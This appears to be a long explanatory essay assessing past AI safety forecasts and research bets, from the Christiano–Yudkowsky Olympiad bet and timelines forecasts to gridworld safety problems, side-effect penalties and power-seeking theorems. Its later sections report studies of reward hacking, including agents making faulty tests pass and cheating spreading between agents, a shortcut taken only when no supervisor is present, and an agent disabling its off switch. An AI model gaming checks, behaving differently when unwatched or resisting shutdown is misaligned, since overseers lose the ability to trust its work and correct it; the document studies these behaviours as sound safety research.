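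| Progress speeds up sharply once AI does AI research | Experiments help until then, but their lessons must hold for much stronger systems |

Yudkowsky also argued in 2008 that testing can't guarantee that an AI has the right values. That concern, like MIRI's later argument about misleading tests, doesn't depend on the speed of takeoff.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a disagreement about takeoff that events could settle soon. The best one they found concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which secondary-school students get six hard problems. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an 8% chance that an AI would be good enough for a gold medal in at least one contest from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

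In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky's side had won. Under the logarithmic rule, the possible scores in bits were:

| | An AI reaches gold | No AI reaches gold |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano (8%) | −3.64 | −0.12 |
| Yudkowsky (16%) | −2.64 | −0.25 |
| Yudkowsky's advantage | +1.00 | −0.13 |

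Yudkowsky gained one bit because his 16% was twice Christiano's 8%. If no AI had reached gold, Christiano would have gained about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Both men thought gold unlikely, and someone who had answered 50% would have scored −1, better than either of them. The result is at least as much evidence of how far both underestimated AI progress as of which of them understood it better.

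One bit of evidence would lead someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally to give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. A commenter objected that this was far too much for a question neither man had studied closely, and suggested a factor nearer 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the remark about weights to a footnote.

He had also said beforehand that he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, if Yudkowsky won. But he said he would update somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. He also warned that the result would provide little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving.

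Christiano had made a separate forecast of 4% for an AI solving the "hardest problem", and he set a rule for choosing that problem in advance to avoid arguments afterwards. Problem 6 would count unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case, problem 3 would count instead. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, though it took longer than the contest allows. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted, and no AI solved it. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, and both gold-winning models failed on it. These results did not contradict Christiano's forecast, and they did not count against Yudkowsky, who never gave a probability for that question.

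Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal was weak evidence of new ability. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates most problems between 5 and 50 for difficulty. The models solved five problems rated 5 to 25 and missed one rated 50. Google had already announced a model that solved a problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40. The contest therefore had no problems between 25 and 50, the range where a new skill would have shown. Epoch AI did credit the models with reliability, since each produced five proofs without a logical gap in a single attempt.

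This argument is right about what people learned in July 2025, but it doesn't justify the 2022 forecasts, because the earlier results that made the medal unsurprising were surprising to someone who had given gold an 8% chance. Christiano's mistake was partly about the contest. A former silver medallist had warned in a comment on his post that in a lucky year an AI might score 35 points, the score reached in 2025, while being nowhere near solving a hard combinatorics problem. AI has since gone far beyond school mathematics, but the bet has no other terms left to settle.

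### What the evidence shows by late 2026

The idea that weaker systems would give no useful warning has proved wrong. People have used language models widely since ChatGPT came out in 2022, and safety researchers have had years to experiment on them. According to figures Ngo cites in *What just happened?*, investment in AI accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies' capital spending exceeded the world's investment in oil and gas production. This is very different from the fast-takeoff picture of an unimpressive program in a basement. Researchers could also watch models disobey instructions or exploit their tests while the damage was still small.

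Christiano was right about this, but his economic forecast is untested. World output hasn't doubled in four years, and nothing suggests it is about to. If AI research accelerated dramatically before the wider economy did, output could double in one year without a four-year doubling first. Christiano's forecast would then be wrong, even though there had been years of warning. Economic growth may also be a poor warning sign, since people could lose control of AI before its effects show up in the statistics.

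Today's AI came mostly from building larger systems and improving known methods, not from a single decisive insight. Hanson had written in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that one team was quite unlikely to find an innovation that would take a tiny AI to world domination within weeks. Yudkowsky did better on a related question when he insisted in 2008 that AI would succeed by learning and that having programmers type in large stores of facts would fail.

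Past progress can't rule out a new kind of AI that suddenly overtakes deep learning. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds none of the arguments for a large jump convincing, but calls the question open because many thinkers disagree. Anyone still betting on a jump needs a specific reason to expect one.

No project has pulled far ahead yet. OpenAI and Google solved the same five problems at the same Olympiad, and so did a smaller company, Harmonic, using a different method. The leading companies train similar kinds of neural network, which was one of Yudkowsky's conditions for a global takeoff. But there are only a few of these companies and they keep much of their work secret, both of which were among his conditions for a local takeoff.

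Close competition today wouldn't prevent one project from pulling far ahead later. If AI ability doubles once a year, a project with a seven-day lead is about 1% ahead of its nearest rival. If it doubles every day, the same lead makes the project 128 times as capable. Whether one project can pull far ahead therefore depends largely on how fast AI improves once AI does AI research.

Whether the fast-takeoff premise was wrong remains the most important open question, and the evidence is mixed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the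 trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

The next month Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, said that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements can both be true, since AI may have kept progress on trend when it would otherwise have slowed, or its effect may have grown since the company collected its figures. Neither statement describes an intelligence explosion, and an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

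In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that self-improving AI would either stall or explode, because only a precise balance would keep its progress on a human timescale. The present stage looks more like the gradual takeoff Christiano described, with AI doing part of the work and progress staying roughly steady. But Yudkowsky expected the "real FOOM" only once an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook, and an AI that needs people to steer most of its code changes hasn't reached that point.

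A steady rate of progress now is limited evidence about the rate later. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast. If AI did 90%, it would go ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. Progress could therefore look ordinary for years and then accelerate sharply as AI takes over the last human tasks.

The calculation assumes that nothing else slows AI progress, and researchers now disagree about that. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* suggested in 2008 that a working AI would consist mostly of learned numbers, and so would have great difficulty rewriting itself. Another replied that it could build a better successor instead. Both points describe current systems well. AI can help to design its successor, but developers must then train the new model, and both training and experiments use scarce chips. If better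 software can make up for the shortage, progress could keep accelerating on existing hardware. If it can't, each round of improvement will have to wait for more chips.

Ngo doesn't expect a runaway driven by software alone, but reports that Tom Davidson, Ryan Greenblatt and Christiano himself all take the possibility seriously. Christiano's inclusion shows how far the argument has moved since 2008. Someone can accept that weak AI arrived gradually and still fear a very fast final stage. Experiments on today's models are clearly worth doing, but a method that works on them may have to keep working through several generations of successors before anyone has time to test it again.

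## How did bets on the arrival date of advanced AI fare?

The sooner AI takes over AI research, the less safety work people can finish first. Someone who expects this to happen in thirty years can sensibly start a doctorate, help build a research field or work on basic theory, while someone who expects it in three years has to work on current systems with people who already have the skills.

### Ten years or two

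Imagine a funder who can pay for only one of two programmes. One takes ten years to train new researchers and develop a theory, and is worth 10 points if it finishes before advanced AI arrives. The other takes two years to improve safety methods for existing systems, and is worth 4 points if it finishes in time. Either is worth nothing if AI arrives first. The better choice depends on the funder's view of the date:

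| | Early view | Late view |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI arrives within 2 years | 10% | 2% |
| Chance that it arrives in 2 to 10 years | 60% | 18% |
| Chance that it arrives later | 30% | 80% |
| Expected value of the ten-year programme | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Expected value of the two-year programme | 3.6 | 3.9 |

The short programme is worth nearly the same on both views, while the long one loses most of its value if the early view is right. But if the long programme were still worth 2 points when AI interrupted it, perhaps because it had already trained some good people, it would be worth more on the early view too, at 4.4 points to the short programme's 3.6.

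### The biological-anchors forecast

The best-known case for a late date came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, estimated when developers would be able to train transformative AI. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she defined this as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. The forecast had three steps:

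1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI. Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses, or "anchors". Most started from the computing power of a human brain, and one from all the computation in animal brains over the whole of evolution.
2. Estimate how fast the available computation is growing, through higher spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms that achieve more with the same chips.
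3. Find the year when the available computation reaches the required amount.

Cotra's median, the date by which she thought arrival had a 50% chance, was about 2050.

Most of the method has held up, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* AI did improve largely through more computation, and Cotra came close on spending and chip prices. Her big error was expecting algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. She also made some smaller underestimates, and effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had forecast. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at a steady 3.6-fold rate and about 12 years at 10.7-fold.

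Cotra's main evidence on algorithms came from image recognition, where the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She adjusted this rate downwards because researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear benchmark. She also wrote that she had done "very little research" on this part of the model, and a critic, Nostalgebraist, complained that she had spent her time on the wrong parts. Her public admission of the weakness counts in her favour in an ex ante score. Her range of dates was still too narrow, since she gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as those that became typical by 2026.

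Cotra (2022) revised the forecast in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moving her median to 2040 and raising her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her most important reason was that AI might not need to automate all of science to transform the world. If it automated AI research alone, the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. Deep learning had also kept improving, and the original report had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Cotra acknowledged that she had an incentive to update too slowly, because a big change would make her earlier view look less reasonable.

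Moving the median by ten years did not necessarily change the best plan. On Cotra's 2020 numbers, a ten-year programme starting that year had a better than 90% chance of finishing before transformative AI. On her 2022 numbers, one starting in 2022 still had roughly an 80% chance, the same as in the late view above. Cotra thought her own career choices looked at least as good as before. In theory, Open Philanthropy should move money from other causes to AI risk, but a shortage of people to find and assess grants was already limiting its spending. She expected the main practical effect to be that she would recruit people more urgently.

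### Did a late date control the money?

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) claimed that forecasts like Cotra's had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding. He recalled its staff telling him that MIRI should expect grant decisions to be based on roughly her timelines. He asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines had been able to direct substantial money before ChatGPT's release.

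According to one reply, most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding was aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than the ones Yudkowsky described. Many staff had thought they could do more good in those scenarios. The 2020 draft also carried a warning that its conclusions did not yet represent an institutional view. Both sides were relying largely on memory, and a list of grants sorted by assumed timeline would be much better evidence.

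Yudkowsky had also blamed effective altruists in Oxford, whose beliefs are better documented. In 2017 eight staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each drew a probability curve for when human-level AI would arrive. The person who ran the exercise reported under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that their medians ran from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. The eight did not all expect a thirty-year wait, though the exercise does not show how Open Philanthropy chose its grants.

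The same commenter recalled that in 2017 a couple of leading safety researchers were arguing that advanced AI was about five years away. They were right that larger models would bring rapid progress, but their date was far too early.

### Bets on a very short wait

Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy and others founded in 2022, based its research on the belief that advanced AI might be only a few years away. In 2023 it turned to "cognitive emulation", a plan to build powerful AI out of parts that people can understand. The leading developers have kept building opaque neural networks. Conjecture could therefore be right about the date without its research being used in those developers' systems.

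The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, made short timelines famous in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier worked at OpenAI. Despite the title, 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year and not his median, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained when the scenario came out. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians of Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental work:

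| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

Kokotajlo's largest change came in 2020, when his median estimate fell from about 2050 to 2030. He was using Cotra's model but had changed its inputs to ones he found more plausible. Two people could therefore accept the same method and get dates twenty years apart, which is a reason to treat the date it gave as a personal judgement.

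According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the world was moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed by August 2026. The scenario had predicted the automation of coding in early 2026 well. But it had wrongly predicted that by August China would have merged its AI projects into one national effort and the public would care more about AI.

### Todd's scoring

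Benjamin Todd, who writes about careers and AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, included his own:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
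| Length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve a major open mathematics problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

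Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Todd's predictions for the two tests in the table were higher than most people's but still much too low. He gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. His median forecast for total revenue at the leading AI companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026, which may have been too high.

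The misses are correlated because many of the answers depended on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. A forecaster who wrongly expected the faster trend to end would have underestimated progress on almost every test in the table. Most forecasters also expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now, and they were right. Because Cotra defined transformative AI by economic growth, that leaves her 2050 median formally open, though few people now defend that date.

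Cotra has since underestimated AI capabilities again. In January 2026 she published forecasts for the year, and within weeks she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her software engineering forecasts already looked much too conservative.

### The forecasts in late 2026

On 10 November the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

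Their biggest reason was a report from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this the group calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%.

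That is a strong reason to revise the model, but the new dates depend on a rough estimate for one company. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up the month before. The forecasting group also says it published quickly and may have made modelling errors. A forecast that can move this far in three months is a poor basis for a research plan that takes years to change.

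Other informed people still expect a longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. A six-year research programme starting now would probably finish in time if Erdil's median is right, but probably not if the AI Futures Project's view is.

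### The price of being wrong

A team that assumes too late a date may not finish its work before people need it, and if the result is a catastrophe there is no second attempt. A team that assumes too early a date can usually try again, but it may have exhausted its staff, spent its money and lost the trust of people who heard its warnings. It will also have fewer trained colleagues, because it decided that training them would take too long. This asymmetry justifies some preparation for early dates, even by people who think them unlikely. It doesn't justify committing all of a field's resources to each early date, because a field that does this every few years will have little left when one of the dates turns out to be right.

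MIRI's research is the clearest example so far of work left unfinished. Its theory of ideal reasoning was not ready when deep learning took over, and it abandoned its second programme partly because the research was moving too slowly for the time it thought was left. Newer plans may also go unfinished, and *Have we already lost?* (2026) calls faster AI progress bad news for any that needed more time. Shorter projects have done better. A student who began a five-year doctorate in 2020, when Cotra's median forecast was 2050, finished in time to work on today's models. A ten-year programme begun that same year has four years left.

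The five-year forecasts of 2017 were clearly too early, though it isn't known what people lost by acting on them. Some newer bets will soon be tested too. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6%.

*AI 2027* has already hurt its authors' credibility somewhat. When they published longer timelines around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported that an expert had postponed the end of humanity, as if the group had once been sure of 2027. Yudkowsky thinks they gave up future credibility for short-term attention by choosing that title. Another commenter replied that nobody will hold the title against them if AI has plainly stopped looking like a normal technology by the end of 2027, and that if it hasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have helped.

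## What became of safety research designed for reward-maximising agents?

Correctly predicting when advanced AI will arrive is little help if nobody has prepared for the form it takes. Between about 2015 and 2019, many safety researchers pictured advanced AI as an agent that starts from scratch and learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. Programmers would have to write the reward, as a game designer writes the scoring rules. The agent would know nothing about people beyond what the reward and its environment taught it, so it would ignore anything the programmers had left out.

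This was a reasonable guess because reinforcement learning had produced AlphaGo and was making quick progress on video games. Christiano has since said that in 2018 and 2019 he mainly expected systems that used most of their computing power for reinforcement learning, like AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing itself. The leverage assumption was that badly written rewards would be a major cause of accidents, and that researchers could study such mistakes early, in small simulations.

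### The cleaning robot and the grids

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five problems that were ready for experiments. The authors included all four technical advisors who reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy that year. They used an office-cleaning robot as their example:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean.
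- **Reward hacking.** It earns reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** People can't check every decision, such as which stray objects it may throw away.
- **Safe exploration.** It experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also discussed systems that don't use reinforcement learning, and it did not rely on scenarios about superintelligence. Its list of problems therefore depended less on one particular future than some of the solutions that followed.

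One proposed solution was to stop giving the robot a fixed reward. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot both work towards the person's goals, but only the person knows what they are. The robot has to infer them from the person's behaviour, and its uncertainty gives it a reason to let the person switch it off. Suppose the robot estimates that a planned action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 2 points on average, and shutting down is worth 0. Letting the person decide is worth 6 on average, if the person reliably stops the action when it would do harm and allows it otherwise. This advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes, and disappears if the robot is certain what the person wants. Amodei and colleagues thought that practical systems with a rich enough understanding of people were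 still a long way off.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned eight safety problems into games on small grids. The agent sees its reward but never sees a second score, which measures what the designers wanted. In the boat race, for example, the agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, so it can collect points by stepping back and forth on one tile without ever completing a lap.

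Leike and colleagues trained two recent reinforcement learning agents on the games for a million steps. In four games, including the boat race, both agents learned to earn high rewards while doing badly on the hidden score. The researchers expected this, because neither agent had any way to work out what its designers meant.

### A side-effect penalty on one grid

In another of the games, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point for every step. A box blocks the direct route. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good, and reach the goal in five steps. Or it can take seven steps and push the box to the right, where the agent could later push it back. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the short route a visible score of 45 and the detour 43, so an agent that maximises its reward traps the box.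 The hidden score subtracts 10 points for trapping the box, which leaves 35 for the short route and 43 for the detour.

The designers could add a penalty for trapping boxes, but then they would need one for every vase and electrical socket too. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a general penalty called attainable utility preservation. The designers choose some auxiliary goals, which need not have anything to do with the task. Before each move, the agent works out how much the move would change its ability to achieve those goals, compared with doing nothing. It then maximises:

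reward − λ × (total change in ability ÷ total ability after doing nothing)

The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, returning the box to its starting place and standing in the top left corner, and that after doing nothing the agent could earn 10 points on each. With invented numbers for the rest, and counting only the penalty for the push itself, the choice looks like this:

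| | Push the box down | Push the box right |
|---|---|---|
| Visible score | 45 | 43 |
| Ability to return the box | falls from 10 to 0 | falls from 10 to 8 |
| Ability to reach the corner | falls from 10 to 8 | falls from 10 to 8 |
| Change as a share of total ability | 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6 | 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 |
| Score after the penalty, if λ is 10 | 39 | 41 |

The agent now takes the detour. If λ were below 5, it would still trap the box. If λ is too high, the agent stops doing its job. In the paper's experiments, where reaching the goal was worth 1 point, agents with λ above 1 never reached it.

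Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals could be random. Five were enough to keep the agent from trapping the box, probably because trapping it interferes with many different goals.

A side-effect penalty depends on what the agent compares the world with. If the agent compares it with how it started, the agent is penalised even when the hands of a clock move. If a robot rewarded for saving a vase from the rubbish compares the world with one in which it never acted, it might save the vase, collect the reward and then throw the vase away. Turner and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But the simplest version of their agent still disabled its off switch in one test, because a one-step comparison missed the delayed effects.

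### What language models changed

Telling a machine what people ordinarily want became a much smaller problem with language models. Before developers set any reward, a language model has already learned from a vast amount of writing about what people like, fear and complain about. A user can therefore ask it to tidy a set of files without listing everything it mustn't delete.

Some of the tools also lost their obvious use. The side-effect penalty requires a "do nothing" move and an estimate of how well the agent could achieve each auxiliary goal. Both are hard to define for a chatbot writing an essay.

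Rohin Shah, who joined the field in late 2017, first saw the problem as designing a goal for an AI to maximise. He now says this was clearly wrong. He had probably stopped worrying much about small errors in such a goal by mid-2019, but he finished some projects based on the older view, partly because he had a doctoral thesis to write.

Christiano says he never expected AI to kill everyone because it failed to understand that people would disapprove. He worried more about systems whose plans are too clever for people to follow, and about systems that behave well only until they can get away with behaving badly. A language model's knowledge of what people want does little to remove either danger, since a model can describe what a person wants and still do something different.

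Researchers still argue about how much progress this was. Some say that building a robot that cleans a house without breaking anything would solve a large part of the problem as described in 2019. Others point to warnings from the time that methods for stopping an agent from breaking vases might fail on superintelligence. The progress is real for the practical accidents that Amodei and colleagues wrote about, but it is much weaker evidence about systems that people can't supervise.

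### Turner's reassessment

Some people doubted the value of side-effect penalties from early on. *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* quotes Oliver Habryka, a grantmaker who supported Turner in 2019 but thought this line of work "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the central problems of alignment. Habryka said he supported Turner because of the way Turner worked.

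Turner then tried to prove that AI agents would tend to seek power. As Turner and Tadepalli summarise the main result, if an agent can observe its whole environment, for most reward functions some optimal strategy keeps the agent running and its options open. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, staying on is optimal three times in four.

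The theorem is about agents that choose optimally. In 2021 Turner told the AXRP podcast that maximising an objective seemed the wrong way to think about producing an aligned AI. In July 2022 he concluded that he had also misunderstood what reward does in training. Reward changes the numbers inside a network to strengthen whatever led to the rewarded action, so the finished system need not aim at reward. A robot rewarded for emptying bins might end up pursuing empty bins, tidy-looking rooms or the reward signal itself, because all three could have earned the same reward during training.

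Turner lists this among his mistakes and says he had spent thousands of hours proving theorems about agents that optimise reward. He thinks the power-seeking research was better than nothing, but finds it hard to imagine anyone ever saying that alignment would have failed without it. Another researcher, who had also given up on side-effect penalties, was more positive and had often used the power-seeking paper to explain the danger to machine learning researchers.

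Turner's later view also has critics, who point out that systems like AlphaZero do search ahead for moves that lead to high reward. Turner and Tadepalli had meanwhile extended the power-seeking result to many kinds of agent that don't choose optimally, so his doubts about reward don't make all the mathematics irrelevant.

### Reinforcement learning returns

Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. The tests are again a reward that somebody had to write, and a model may learn to pass them without doing the job. This matches only part of what the earlier research assumed, because the training starts from a model that has already learned a great deal about people.

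*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned the 2017 gridworlds into text and tested language models on them. In one game, taking a shortcut is punished only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always includes the penalty. GPT-5-mini averaged 28 on the visible score and 13 on the hidden one.

The models had not been told what the games were for, so some of their failures may have come from confusion. When the researchers told one model to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still less than half of what a related reasoning model scored without any explanation. Confusion could also make a model look safe. One model did well in the off-switch game because it mistook the tile that could shut it down for an object to collect.

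Çağatan and Zhao's training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained smaller models, which had done badly on both scores, to maximise the visible reward. In the boat race, the larger of these models reached a visible score of about 22 by stepping back and forth, while their hidden score ended near 0. More detailed feedback and prompts that encouraged exploration did not fix similar failures in other games. These were small models in toy worlds, but the experiment shows that training on a reward can itself create a gap between the visible and hidden scores.

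### Cheating among 20,000 agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads between AI agents. The agents wrote programs for problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. They were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

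Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each session of a model as one agent. They used six commercial models, but about 80% of the agents ran on a single one, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. In many experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work:

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before anyone had submitted work | 33% |
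| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat in the record after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| New problem with an empty record, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| New problem with an empty record, after an empty record the first time | 32% |

The reviewer had rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents who saw them still cheated. The high rate in new teams came from one sentence in their instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid showed that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

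Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. Behaviour varied widely between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

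These agents received no reward, and their weights did not change. The study therefore shows that models will exploit a faulty check, but not that they are trying to maximise reward. Vaid suggests that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission to cheat, and that they also learn how to cheat from a teammate's example. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a faulty test, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

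It is still unclear whether reinforcement learning produces systems that pursue reward for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that such systems might try to disempower humans once they are capable enough.

### What researchers still use

The early descriptions of the problem have lasted better than the solutions. Amodei and colleagues suggested leaving a deliberate weakness in a system as a "trip wire" and watching whether the agent exploits it. Vaid's faulty tests work in much the same way. Vaid also advises accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, a practical counterpart to the gridworlds' hidden score. But Leike and colleagues left out problems involving several agents because these were hard to turn into grids, so their gridworlds could not have revealed cheating that spreads through a team.

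Overman and Bayati (2026) put the side-effect penalty to a new use in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replacing its auxiliary goals with scores from several weaker overseers, which can be smaller AI models. Their program penalises an action if the overseers score it very differently from a cautious default. It raises λ after a harmful result and lowers it after a safe one. In a test on software tasks, the weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that the researchers had deliberately misaligned.

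Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning was right that an AI should learn from people what they want. Developers adopted that idea in a different form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly.

Newer work on reward hacking mostly starts from language models. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists MONA, a Google DeepMind method that rewards each step according to an overseer's judgement of it, so the agent gains nothing from a long scheme the overseer doesn't understand. It also lists Turner among the researchers working on inoculation prompting, in which developers openly ask a model for mild misbehaviour during training so it is less likely to learn to misbehave in general.

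## Did the bet on aligning ordinary deep learning pay off?

RLHF came out of a larger bet that Christiano described in November 2016. He thought developers might build AI as capable as people by scaling up known methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He called this prosaic AI and argued that alignment researchers should make it their main subject.

The bet combined a prediction that advanced AI might come from ordinary deep learning with a research plan to align such AI without first finding a deeper theory of intelligence. The prediction has held up very well, but it is still unclear whether the plan will work.

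### A 10% chance worth working on

Christiano put the chance of prosaic AI at more than 10%, and his case for working on it didn't require a much higher figure. Researchers could start at once, because the details they lacked, such as the exact design of the network, made little difference to the problems they already knew about. Prosaic AI was also more likely if advanced AI came soon, and Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as valuable if AI arrived within 15 years than if it arrived later. If work counts ten times as much in a future with a 10% chance, that future contributes about as much to a plan's value as all the others combined.

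Many people at MIRI thought that nobody could align prosaic AI. Christiano replied that to show this they would have to rule out every possible method, and that no argument he had seen came close. He added that a convincing argument that it was impossible would also be valuable, because it would give developers a strong reason to agree on limits. In *What just happened?*, Ngo objects that this way of dividing the options left out the possibility of using a deeper theory of intelligence to align ordinary neural networks.

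The bet was a good decision given what people knew in 2016. Christiano wrote down the premise, gave it a modest probability and explained why the work would be useful even if the premise failed. Later events supported the premise, since today's AI systems are scaled-up neural networks, though language models came before the heavy reinforcement learning he had expected.

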